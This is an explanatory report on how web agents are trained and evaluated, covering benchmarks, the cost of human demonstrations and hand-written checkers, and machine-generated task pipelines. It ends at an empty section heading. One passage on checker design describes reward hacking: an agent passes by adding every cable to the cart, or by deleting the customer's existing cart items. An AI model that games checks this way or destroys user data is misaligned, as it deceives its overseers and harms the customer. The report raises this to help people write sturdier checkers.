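# Training web agents with fewer human demonstrations and ground-truth rewards

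## What a web agent is and what it is trained on

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser to carry out a written instruction, such as to book a table or file a bug report. It clicks, types and scrolls from page to page until it stops and reports back. Developers have usually trained these models using recordings of humans doing tasks in a browser and success checks written by hand for each task. Both are expensive and go out of date as websites change, so researchers have looked for training signals that machines can produce instead.

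### The loop

At each step, software sends the model the instruction, the current page and a record of its earlier actions. The model returns one action, the browser executes it, the site responds with a new or changed page, and the cycle repeats. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* describes a commercial system that takes text, screenshots and a history of recent actions as input and outputs a call for the next action.

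The model can receive the page in several forms. A screenshot shows what a person would see. The DOM (document object model) represents the page's code as a tree of nested elements, including many that never appear on screen. The accessibility tree is a simpler tree that browsers build for screen readers. It keeps the buttons, links and text fields with their labels and drops most of the layout. Some agents receive both a screenshot and one of the trees.

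Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, write the loop as a partially observable decision process. At step $t$ the site has a true state $s_t$, which includes its database and whatever its server has stored about the cart. The agent never sees $s_t$. It sees an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. With $g$ for the instruction, the agent is a policy

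$$\pi(a_t \mid g, o_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

a probability for every possible next action given everything so far. A complete attempt with $T$ actions is a trajectory:

$$\tau = (g, o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{T-1}, o_T).$$

The gap between $s_t$ and $o_t$ has practical consequences. A page can display "added to cart" while the server has stored the wrong colour.

### One task, worked through

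Take a shop site and the instruction "put the cheapest white USB-C cable with at least four stars in the cart". A human demonstration of it might run like this:

| Step | Page the person sees | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Home page with a search box | Type "white usb-c cable", press Enter |
| 1 | Results in order of relevance | Tick the filter "4 stars and up" |
| 2 | Fewer results, same order | Sort by price, lowest first |
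| 3 | A black cable on top, one that comes in white below it | Click the second cable |
| 4 | Product page, colour preset to black | Choose "White" |
| 5 | Product page, colour now white | Click "Add to cart" |
| 6 | Cart page with one cable | Stop |

The recording contains the pages and the person's actions, but not their reason for skipping the top result or the page they would have seen if they had clicked it.

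A checker for the same task is a short program that runs after the agent stops. It would look up the cart in the shop's database and test that it holds exactly one item, a white USB-C cable with an average rating of 4.0 or more. Checking that the cable is the cheapest takes more work, because the program has to find every qualifying cable in the catalogue and compare prices. The programmer could store the right product number instead, which is quicker to write but can become wrong if the shop changes a price. Someone also has to decide what the instruction leaves open, such as whether shipping counts towards the price.

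All this assumes access to the shop's database. There is no such access on somebody else's site, and the visible page may not show whether the agent completed the task. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a form that appears to go through without showing the agent whether it filled in each field correctly.

An early research environment shows what a programmed reward looks like when the researchers do own the shop. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated store with 1.18 million products taken from Amazon and scored each purchase with a formula:

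$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

Suppose the instruction asks for a braided white cable under ten dollars. That is one attribute (braided), one option (white) and a price limit, so the denominator is 3. An agent that buys a braided black cable for eight dollars earns 2/3. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the score when the product is clearly the wrong type. The formula needs no human to grade a purchase, but it relies on 12,087 instructions written by crowdworkers and a list of attributes that the researchers filtered by hand. It checks only whether the price is within a limit, so it could not score our cable task, which asks for the cheapest cable. Only a score of 1 counts as success, and in 2022 the best model succeeded on 29% of the tasks, compared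 with 59% for expert human shoppers.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce the actions in human demonstrations. Each row of the table above becomes a training example, and training makes the person's action more likely given the instruction and everything up to that page. The model takes no actions of its own during training and needs no reward. Yao and colleagues trained their WebShop agent to write search queries this way, using 1,421 instruction-query pairs from 1,012 human trajectories.

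The weakness of training on recordings, as Zhang and colleagues stress, is that the model never observes what follows an action the demonstrator did not take. If the trained agent clicks the black cable at step 3, it lands on a page that no demonstration visited, and it has no example of how to go back. Hu and colleagues cite the standard result on how such errors compound. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step over $H$ steps, the expected number of mistakes is on the order of $H\epsilon$, but once mistakes lead the agent to unfamiliar pages, the number can grow as $H^2\epsilon$ in the worst case. For a 1% error rate and 50 steps, ignoring constants, that is half a mistake in the first case and 25 in the worst.

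In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself. After each attempt, a checker or a substitute for one returns a score, typically 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The agent learns from its own mistakes and can find a shorter route than the demonstrator took. Many developers start with imitation so that the agent succeeds at least occasionally before reinforcement learning begins.

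A score that arrives only at the end is hard to learn from. If the agent searches and filters correctly in the cable task but then picks the black cable, the attempt scores 0, which counts against the search and the filter as much as the wrong click. An attempt that succeeds despite two pointless detours scores 1, so training reinforces the detours too. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as tasks get longer because a single score has to be spread over more actions.

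Long tasks also make success rare. If an agent has an 80% chance of choosing well at each step, and any bad choice ruins the attempt, it finishes a seven-step task about 21% of the time and a thirty-step task about once in 800 tries. When every attempt in a batch scores 0, the scores give the training procedure no way to separate better attempts from worse ones.

### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks recur in this literature, and they differ mainly in where the pages come from.

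Mind2Web (2023) pairs crowdsourced tasks with human trajectories and saved copies of the pages. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that the saved copies are incomplete, so an agent cannot explore and can only follow the annotated path. They also checked 650 Mind2Web tasks against the live web and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated trajectories.

WebArena has 812 tasks on working websites that researchers run on their own servers and can therefore reset and inspect. *Surfer 2* (2025) lists the sites as GitLab, Reddit, a shop called OneStopShop, the management system behind an online store, OpenStreetMap and the English Wikipedia. According to *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), hand-written checks grade the agent's work. For questions, a rule compares the agent's answer with a stored one, sometimes using a language model to allow for different wording. For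 tasks that change something, a program inspects the final page or the database. People completed 78% of the tasks, according to *WebATLAS* (2025).

Many training papers use WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena whose 165 tasks first appeared in a collection called VisualAgentBench, according to *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026). *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a later release, WebArena-Verified, which keeps the setting but audits the tasks and reference answers and replaces the checks with deterministic ones. Even self-hosted benchmarks can lose tasks over time. In October 2026, *Web$hell* (2026) had to leave out 23 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data behind them could no longer be downloaded.

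WebVoyager tests agents on 643 tasks across 15 live websites, with a model as judge. Some of the tasks were adapted from Mind2Web, and a language model generated more from those. Xue and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was too easy, so they tested a deliberately simple agent that searches Google and clicks a result to look for the answer. It succeeded on 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

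Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. It takes 167 tasks unchanged from Mind2Web, and the rest are rewritten, borrowed from a related set or new. Tasks are graded by the number of steps a human annotator needed, with 83 easy (up to five steps), 143 medium (six to ten) and 74 hard (more than ten). The crude search agent completes 22% of all the tasks but only about 3% of the hard ones. Three quarters of the tasks took a person ten steps or fewer, which is still short compared with the interface tasks of 50 to 200 steps that Hu and colleagues describe. Human annotators or WebJudge, a model-based judge that the same group developed, decide whether an agent has succeeded.

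### Where the best agents stand

WebVoyager leaves little room for improvement. The agent published with the benchmark reached 44.3% from text and 59.1% with screenshots, according to *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026). *HyWe* (2026), from October, lists GPT-5 at 90.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 88.0%. Small differences between scores this high mean little, because research groups drop different outdated tasks before testing. *RMSWeb* (2026) notes that one common subset has 595 tasks, while its own has 588.

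*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that WebArena scores rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months. *OpAgent* (2026) reports a higher score of 71.6%, which topped the leaderboard in January 2026 and is not far below the human score of 78%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reports that the model scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified.

The Online-Mind2Web scores are the hardest to interpret. In 2025 the best agent that Xue and colleagues tested, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the tasks by human judgement. A year later OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4, working from screenshots alone. Yet HyWe lists the newer GPT-5.5 at 74.7%, and a customer quoted in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* put Opus 4.8 at 84%, above GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be that much worse at browsing than GPT-5.4, so the gap more likely comes from differences in the judge and in the software around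 the model. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a page that collects published scores, lists an agent called Navigator at 78.7% with human graders and 64.7% with WebJudge, so the choice of judge can shift a score by 14 points. The highest entry there, 97.0%, comes from a vendor that used its own judge. Independent evaluation would help, but Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard has paused adding new models.

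None of these figures comes from the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, but gives no success rate for WebArena or Online-Mind2Web, so the best score current models could reach on those older benchmarks is probably higher than the best published one. Newer tests leave more room for improvement. On *WebArena-Pro* (November 2026), GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 tie at 62.3%, each running inside its maker's coding agent. Scores there also depend a good deal on the software around the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scores 48.0% in one such setup and 30.3% in another. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) asks agents to turn what they find into finished products such as slides, and most of those tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, almost never complete a task in full.

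Most research on training methods involves agents that perform well below this level. Of the fourteen openly available agents in Hu and colleagues' comparison table, twelve have at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards. OpAgent's 71.6% comes from a system in which several specialised modules plan, act and correct errors. The single model that its developers trained by reinforcement learning reached 38.1%, even when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

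The leading laboratories publish little about how they train web agents. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits years of work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but does not describe the browsing tasks or the rewards. Published evidence on training without human demonstrations and checks therefore comes largely from small open models, which start from low scores and often learn from a larger model's output. A method that improves such a model may help less with one that already completes most of the tasks.

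## What human demonstrations and checked rewards cost

Published prices for recording a person doing a web task are below a dollar per recording, so a hundred thousand recordings would cost less than $100,000. Most of the difficulty is in checking the quality of the recordings, replacing them when websites change, and getting permission to record work people do behind a login. Checked rewards cost far more from the start because someone has to build a practice site for the agent and write a test for every task.

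### Paying people to record tasks

In 2022, Yao and colleagues paid crowdworkers $0.70 for each completed WebShop trajectory and $0.15 for each written instruction. At those rates, their 12,087 instructions cost about $1,800 and their roughly 1,600 demonstrations about $1,100. In *Explorer*, Pahuja, Lu and colleagues (2025) put Mind2Web, the only human-made dataset in their cost comparison, at $0.85 per trajectory, or roughly $2,000 for all 2,350. Their own machine-made trajectories cost about a third as much each.

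WebShop paid workers $0.70 for each completed trajectory, whether or not it was correct, and told them that their score would not affect their pay. Thirteen people had passed a qualifying test of five examples. Eight of them took part in a later evaluation and bought a fully correct product half the time. The best worker succeeded on 69.5% of tasks and the worst on 10%. At these success rates, a developer who kept only the correct trajectories would pay $1.40 for each on average, about $1 from the best worker and $7 from the worst.

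Yao and colleagues attribute many of the failures to impatience. One worker, asked for a stained glass wall lamp with a bronze finish, searched once, clicked a lamp, picked an option and bought it, scoring 0.33. A model that imitates this recording learns to buy the first plausible result. Some low scores came instead from the scoring program, which sometimes missed synonyms that a human grader accepted.

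Quality control adds to the cost of human demonstrations. Pahuja and colleagues note that annotators must be trained and continuously monitored. Barber and Denain, writing with the research group Epoch AI, heard much the same from 18 people at AI laboratories and the startups that supply them with training tasks. One founder told them that finding experts was not especially hard, but managing them and checking their work was. Another interviewee worried about contractors secretly using language models to do the job, in which case the buyer would be paying human rates for a model's work.

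The prices under a dollar are also for short tasks that need no special knowledge. A recording of an hour of accounting work would cost more than $0.85.

### How recordings go out of date

Mind2Web was only about two years old when Xue and colleagues found that 47% of the tasks they sampled from it were invalid or outdated. Some sites had changed their structure, and others had removed features that the tasks needed.

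If a site no longer offers gift cards, the task of buying one is useless for any kind of training. If the site has only moved gift cards to another menu, the old recording shows the wrong clicks, but an agent can still attempt the task and learn from a reward. The 47% covers both cases, so the share of tasks that had become impossible is smaller.

If all the tasks worked at first and the losses came at a steady rate over two years, about 27% of the remaining tasks failed each year. At that rate, a developer with 1,000 demonstrations would need to replace about 270 after the first year, which would cost about $230 at Mind2Web's price. Finding those 270 would take more work than replacing them, because someone would have to try all 1,000 tasks again. Xue and colleagues have promised to replace Online-Mind2Web tasks that stop working with new ones of similar difficulty.

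Hand-written checks on live sites have the same weakness. Mind2Web-Live, another descendant of Mind2Web, tests whether the agent reaches particular web addresses or page elements. When a site changes its addresses, the check can fail an agent that did everything right.

Old demonstrations can also do active harm. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs. Five of the designs imitate the web of a particular year and the sixth is a bare layout. The content and the tasks stay the same throughout, and people complete 97.1% of the tasks in every design. The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen-3 4B, on trajectories from some of the designs and tested it on all six. Its success rates, in per cent, were:

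| Design used for testing | No training | Trained on the 2000 design | Trained on the five dated designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 31.7 |
| 2005 | 18.4 | 19.1 | 30.4 |
| 2010 | 19.4 | 16.5 | 31.7 |
| 2015 | 20.7 | 15.2 | 31.3 |
| 2025 | 18.8 | 9.7 | 31.0 |
| Bare layout | 23.0 | 12.9 | 29.7 |

Training on the oldest design barely helped on that design and roughly halved the model's success on the newest one. Training on five designs helped on every design, including the bare layout, which the model had not seen. Some of that gain may reflect more data, since the method also improved as Ishmam and Marino added trajectories. A gap of 25 years between designs is extreme, and a teacher model produced these trajectories, not people. But human recordings would have the same problem, because they also tie each action to a particular page layout.

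Adding new recordings to an old dataset is not a simple remedy either. Models trained on the bare layout performed worse on it after further training on the 2000 design.

### Correcting a plan instead of recording clicks

Ishmam and Marino ask people for guidance that still applies after a website is redesigned. A person writes the goal and the correct answer, and a language model drafts a plan. The person then tries the task on one design and corrects the plan, adding checkpoints that the agent should reach. The plan must not mention anything specific to that design. For the USB-C cable task, it could include "compare the prices of the white cables with at least four stars" but not "tick the second box in the left-hand column".

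A stronger model, GPT-5, then follows the plan on all six designs, and an automatic evaluator discards the failed attempts. With human-corrected plans, GPT-5 succeeded on 757 of 768 training tasks (98.57%). Without the corrections, it succeeded on 60–70% in a small trial on a subset of the tasks.

The researchers timed both approaches on 20 goals. Recording by hand took an average of 1 minute 57 seconds per goal, with 1.3 retries per task, while correcting a plan took 27 seconds. At those rates, the 128 goals behind the 768 training tasks would take a little over four hours to record by hand, compared with just under one hour to correct the plans. It is unclear whether the recording time covers one design or all six. If it covers one, recording all six by hand would take about 25 hours. The corrected plans can also be reused after the next redesign without more human work.

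The 27 seconds, however, do not include the time people spent writing the goals, finding the answers and setting up the checks, or the cost of running GPT-5. The 98.57% success rate may also overstate the share of trajectories worth imitating. In the published algorithm, GPT-5 receives the correct answer along with the plan, and almost all the checks compare the agent's final answer with the stored one, so a trajectory could pass even if the agent never found the answer on the pages. Still, the gain over uncorrected plans is large enough that the human corrections probably matter.

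### Recording people at work

A crowdworker who demonstrates buying a lamp in a simulated shop reveals almost nothing personal. Recordings of ordinary office work, which Meta tried to collect on a large scale in 2026, are more useful for agents to copy but reveal much more about the worker.

In April Meta began installing a tool called the Model Capability Initiative on the computers of its employees in the United States. The tool collected mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, along with occasional screenshots, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta wanted to build agents that could do work tasks on their own, and it told staff that its models still struggled with basics such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

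According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that they could not opt out on a work laptop. Gmail was among the approved apps, so he suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email on the laptop. He also said that the project had passed a privacy review. Privacy law and worker protections kept the tool out of Europe.

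Meta's workers objected that keystroke tracking could capture passwords, credit card details and immigration documents, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. By early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption. The petition later passed 1,800 signatures.

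On 22 June Meta paused the whole programme. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that documents seen by Reuters had shown that everyone at the company could access sensitive employee data, including private conversations, performance data and transcriptions. A Meta spokesperson quoted in the University of Georgia's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* said the company had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly.

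The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had not cancelled it but indicated that participation would be optional if the programme resumed. The company has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

Voluntary recording would probably collect less data, and people would be most likely to turn it off during the sensitive work that is hardest to find examples of elsewhere. Unlike paid demonstrations, raw recordings of office work also don't include a description of what the employee was trying to do or a check of whether it worked. A person or model would have to add both before the recordings could teach an agent to follow instructions.

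### Building the sites and writing the checks

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt, which is more than human graders can provide. When Xue and colleagues tested six agents on 300 tasks, at least two people labeled each of the 1,800 attempts, and a third settled disagreements. That single evaluation took at least 3,600 labels. At the same rate, a training run that makes 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would need at least 128,000. Developers therefore buy copies of websites where a program can score the attempts.

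*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that a copy of an ordinary website often costs about $20,000. Specialist companies hire overseas developers to reproduce the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, then sell the copies to AI laboratories. OpenAI bought hundreds of them for its ChatGPT Agent, which would cost at least $4 million at that price. A laboratory can reuse a copy for later models without paying again, but the copy will become outdated as the original site changes.

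More faithful copies cost much more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product such as the workplace messaging service Slack. Another warned that the market is full of buggy AI-generated sites that are useless for training.

Tasks are bought separately. Several interviewees said a task, with its instruction and grader, costs $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare.

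The task consists of one sentence and a short program, but the program is hard to write because it has to withstand reward hacking. Suppose the first checker for our cable task tests only whether the right cable is in the cart. An agent can pass by adding every cable in the shop. If the programmer then requires exactly one item, the agent can learn to empty the cart first, deleting whatever the customer had already put there. A third version has to compare the cart before and after the agent acts. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking for such loopholes takes "many many iterations".

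Checkers can also contain mistakes. Ishmam and Marino ran every TimeWarp checker on a set of test answers. Each checker had to accept the stored answer and other correct wordings, and reject near misses and answers to other tasks. In the process, they corrected five stored answers and found two of their 231 goals too subjective for a fixed check.

Tasks also need to be tested for difficulty, because a task that the model always fails or always solves is no use for training. Interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is about 73% in 64 attempts and about 93% in 128. A task with no successes may be impossible, so a careful supplier has another person try to solve it without seeing the answer. This check is in effect a human demonstration, which the buyer pays for to find out whether the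 reward works.

Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. The checker still works at that point, but the developer has to buy a harder task to replace the old one.

### A budget for 1,000 tasks

These prices are enough for a rough budget. Take 1,000 tasks spread over 20 copied sites, or 50 tasks per site:

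| Item | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| 20 copied sites | $400,000 | $6,000,000 |
| 1,000 tasks with graders | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | $8,000,000 |
| Total per task | $600 | $8,000 |

The high figure assumes that every site is as complicated as Slack, which is unlikely. If two of the 20 sites cost $300,000 each and the rest cost $20,000 each, the sites cost $960,000 together, and the total is between about $1.2 million and $3 million, depending on the price of the tasks.

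Two founders told Barber and Denain that a buyer pays four to five times as much for exclusive rights to the material. If the prices in the table are for shared material, exclusive rights would raise the low budget further, to between $2.4 million and $3 million.

Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments, estimates that a laboratory also spends about $2,400 per task on computing during reinforcement learning, or $2.4 million for this set. Barber and Denain argue that laboratories therefore shouldn't buy tasks too cheaply, since a bad $200 task can waste ten times its price in computing. The argument is sensible, but the estimate comes from a company with an interest in selling expensive tasks.

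Large laboratories can afford these prices. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year, which would pay for about 125 sets at the high price. A university group would need a substantial grant to buy one set even at the low price.

Putting more tasks on each site lowers the average cost per task. Barber and Denain report that one site can support hundreds of tasks. With 500 tasks on each $20,000 site, the site's cost per task falls from $400 to $40. Writing and testing each task still costs at least $200, which is then most of the total.

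One human demonstration for each of the 1,000 tasks would add $850 at Mind2Web's price, about 0.14% of the low budget. Even at ten times that price, replacing the demonstrators with a model would save little here. Larger savings would have to come from automating the sites, the tasks and the scoring.

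## Inventing tasks first, then attempting them

The easiest way to get new tasks is to have a language model write them. An agent attempts each task in a browser, and a judge model chooses which attempts to keep. Training another model to imitate those attempts is called rejection fine-tuning. When a strong model (the teacher) makes the attempts and a weaker one (the student) learns from them, this is also a form of distillation. People still write the prompts and pick the sites, but they don't record demonstrations or program checkers.

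### A million websites, 7,463 demonstrations

Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, in *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents*, built a pipeline of this kind called InSTA. It discards most of its material along the way:

| Stage | What remains |
|---|---|
| Take the most-linked sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | 1,000,000 sites |
| A model rejects unsuitable sites and writes one task for each of the others | About 150,000 tasks |
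| An agent attempts each task, and a judge is certain that it succeeded | About 25,000 attempts |
| Drop attempts with under three actions, errors or blocked pages, or where the judge doubts the agent's route | 7,463 demonstrations |

The model that writes the tasks receives the site's address but never opens the site. It also receives some hand-picked examples and instructions to skip any site that has harmful content or needs a login. Each task can have at most 20 words and must not change anything on the site.

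To test the filter, Trabucco and colleagues collected 100 sites, half of them unsuitable. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, classified 97% of them correctly, while Llama 3.1 70B, which processed the million sites, classified 85% correctly. Llama rejected all 50 unsuitable sites but also 15 of the good ones, which matters little with a million sites to choose from.

They then had people try tasks written for another 100 sites, and 89% of the models' tasks were feasible. If that rate held for all 150,000, about 16,500 tasks would be impossible. On obscure sites, more than 80% of the models' tasks were feasible, compared with 40% for a human writer who, like the models, was not allowed to visit the sites. The result shows that the models know more about obscure websites from memory, but they might not write more feasible tasks than a person who had spent a minute looking around the sites.

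An impossible task does limited damage in this design because the agent usually fails and the judge discards the attempt. The greater risk is that the agent makes up an answer and the judge accepts it. The Llama judge's precision was 0.87 when it rated an attempt successful at full confidence, so 13% of the attempts it passed were failures. At that rate, about 970 of the 7,463 demonstrations would be wrong, though the later filters may have removed some of them.

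Trabucco and colleagues estimate that running the agent and judge cost about $6,600 in computing. That is less than $0.05 per attempt but $0.89 per demonstration kept, slightly more than the $0.85 for a human recording in Mind2Web. But InSTA's demonstrations cover 7,463 websites, while competing human datasets cover about 150 popular ones.

### What gains of 149% and 156% amount to

The researchers trained agents on all the human demonstrations in Mind2Web or WebLINX, a similar dataset, and compared them with agents trained on a mix of 80% human data and 20% InSTA data. On the two datasets' own tests, the mix made little difference. On 500 InSTA demonstrations held back from training, the mix raised step accuracy by 149.0% for WebLINX and 156.3% for Mind2Web.

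These are relative gains, and the paper shows the underlying rates only in a bar chart. A gain of 149.0% multiplies accuracy by 2.49. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the agent trained only on WebLINX must have scored below about 40%, and so must the agent trained only on Mind2Web. The reported gains would fit a rise from 10% to 25% or from 30% to 75%.

Step accuracy is also much easier to raise than the share of tasks completed. It measures how often the agent picks the same page element and action as the recording, while completing a task takes a series of good steps.

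The test also favours InSTA. The test's 500 demonstrations come from the same task writer, agent and judge as InSTA's training data, so an agent trained on the mix has learned the habits of the agent that produced them. An agent trained only on human data could choose a different route that works just as well and be marked wrong. The test sites were new to both trained agents, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the experiment can't show how much.

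InSTA data also helped when human data was very scarce. Adding it to 32 human actions raised step accuracy on Mind2Web by a relative 89.5%. The chart stops at 40%, so the gain was at most about 19 percentage points. With 256 human actions, the relative gain fell to 12.1%. At Mind2Web's price and seven actions per demonstration, 256 actions cost about $31, so few developers would need to train with fewer.

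### Looking at the site before writing the task

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) used six websites instead of 150,000 and put more work into each task. Their pipeline, Agent-as-Annotators, copies the way people usually build such datasets, in which a task designer writes the tasks, an annotator carries them out and a supervisor checks the results. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fills all three roles.

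As task designer, the model explores each of the six WebArena sites once for each of 250 invented users, who have different backgrounds and goals. It writes two tasks per visit, 3,000 in all. Because it has been on the site, it can refer to products and code repositories that exist there. It also adds a hint about what success should look like, such as a new file with a particular name.

Gemini attempts each task as the annotator, given only the instruction and a freshly reset site, and then judges the attempt as the supervisor, using the hint. It approved 2,322 attempts, and its success rate ranged from 69% to 85% depending on the site. InSTA's agent succeeded on only 16.7%, but it used a much older model, so better tasks explain only part of the difference.

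Lù and Reddy trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on the 2,322 successful attempts. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Benchmark | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 31.0 | 41.5 | 51.2 |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that involve images) | 28.5 | 33.9 | 49.0 |
| WorkArena L1 (basic office tasks) | 33.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
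| WorkArena++ L2 (longer office tasks) | 2.2 | 9.7 | 41.6 |
| MiniWoB (very small exercises) | 63.2 | 69.0 | 74.7 |

The WebArena tasks were new to the student, but it had trained on the same sites. WorkArena is a stricter test because it runs on ServiceNow, business software that appears nowhere in the training data. Training raised the student's score on WorkArena L1 by 18.2 points, or 60 more successes in 330 attempts. These tasks involve filtering lists, creating records and ordering from a catalogue, which resemble editing a product or filling in a form on the training sites. The student still failed most of the longer office tasks, though its successes rose from about 4 to 18 out of 185. A larger Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored 57.0% on WorkArena L1 without extra training, so switching to it would have raised the score on that benchmark more than the training did.

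The judge let the student learn as much from fewer attempts. The student scored 37.0% on WebArena when trained on all 2,999 attempts, including the failures, and reached the same score with only 715 that the judge had passed. Removing the teacher's written reasoning from the demonstrations hurt more than removing the judge, lowering the score to 33.6%. The evidence for the hints is weaker. In a smaller trial, leaving them out lowered the score by 2.4 points, or nine tasks out of 381, which could easily be chance. Lù and Reddy never compared the judge's rulings with human ones, so the share of false successes among the 2,322 is unknown.

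More data from the same six sites would probably not add much. The last 892 demonstrations improved the WebArena score by only 1.3 points.

### Harder tasks and lower yields

*Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, uses longer tasks. The researchers generated 145,603 demonstrations on about 70,000 websites to train a 7-billion-parameter model. About 28% of the tasks start from pages they selected by type, such as cinema listings or hotels. A model works out what a visitor to the page would want, drafts several tasks and keeps those that are specific, useful, checkable and possible without a login. Before the researchers enforced these criteria, up to 29% of the proposed tasks were impossible or uncheckable, including requests for a flight with no destination.

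Most of the other tasks come from an agent that revises its task while exploring a random site, which is closer to writing the instruction afterwards. The small number remaining are variations on existing tasks, such as the same kind of booking with another airline.

Two models work together on each attempt. One operates the browser, while the other plans and supervises. After every action, the supervisor checks whether the action worked and whether the agent is going round in circles. Three judges then examine the finished attempt from different angles. The share of attempts that pass varies enormously:

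| Kind of task | Attempts passed | Average actions in a passed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring random pages (ClueWeb22 collection) | 43% | 5.1 |
| Restaurant bookings and orders | 31% | 23.0 |
| Hotels | 13% | 28.2 |
| Shopping for one item | 9% | 10.2 |
| Flights | 3% | 21.3 |

Technical problems caused many of the failures. When the researchers ran the browser through Browserbase, a commercial hosting service, the rate rose from 9% to 35% for shopping and from 3% to 11% for flights. Even so, about 70% of the final demonstrations came from exploring random sites, where the tasks are short. The average demonstration has only 6.9 actions.

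Awadallah and colleagues estimate that each trajectory costs $0.59 to $1.08, depending on the model. The estimate is based on 600 trajectories that average 19 steps, which is longer than the typical Mind2Web recording, but it may not include failed attempts. If a flight attempt costs $1 and 11% of attempts pass, each usable demonstration costs about $9, or somewhat less if many attempts crash early. Pahuja and colleagues report that their exploration pipeline costs $0.15 per attempt, or $0.28 per successful trajectory, counting failed attempts.

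Low success rates also make the demonstrations that pass the filter less reliable. Compared with human labels, the Fara judges pass 16.7% of failed attempts and reject 18.4% of successful ones. Suppose 20 out of 100 attempts really succeed. The judges would keep about 16 of those and about 13 of the 80 failures, so 45% of the demonstrations kept would be failed attempts. The judges' true error rates probably differ between kinds of task, but a filter with these error rates lets through the highest share of failed attempts on hard tasks.

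### Borrowing tasks from tutorials

The internet is full of tutorials that people wrote or filmed, such as how to change a browser setting. Each one supplies a task that somebody thought worth doing, along with the steps.

AgentTrek has an agent follow written tutorials in a real browser, and a model that can read images checks the result. *Activity Frames* (2026) lists AgentTrek's cost as about $0.55 per trajectory.

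*TongUI* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) starts from videos on YouTube, Bilibili and TikTok and illustrated articles on WikiHow and Baidu Experience. Speech recognition turns a video's narration into text, and a language model extracts the task and a rough description of each step. Software picks out the frames where the screen changes. A video rarely records exactly where the person clicked, so an existing agent called UI-TARS infers the action from each frame and its description. If its output is unusable, the researchers drop that step and split the tutorial into two shorter trajectories.

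Removing duplicates, irrelevant tutorials and poor trajectories leaves only 33% of the collected material. The remaining dataset has about a million items and covers more than 280 applications, many of them outside the browser. Most items have one to three steps.

Training on TongUI's dataset improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 78.6% to 86.0% on ScreenSpot, and a 3-billion-parameter version from 56.5% to 83.6%. ScreenSpot tests whether a model can find the right button or text on a screenshot, which web tasks require, but not whether it can complete a task. TongUI's weakness is that it doesn't replay the inferred actions. UI-TARS could select the wrong menu item, and the mistake would stay in the dataset unless the filtering model detected it. AgentTrek avoids this by carrying out the steps, but it can only use tutorials whose instructions still work on the current site.

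Old tutorials are less of a problem for TongUI because it never has to visit the site. Its collection includes screen layouts from different years, and Ishmam and Marino's experiments with redesigned websites suggest that this variety helps.

### What invented tasks leave out

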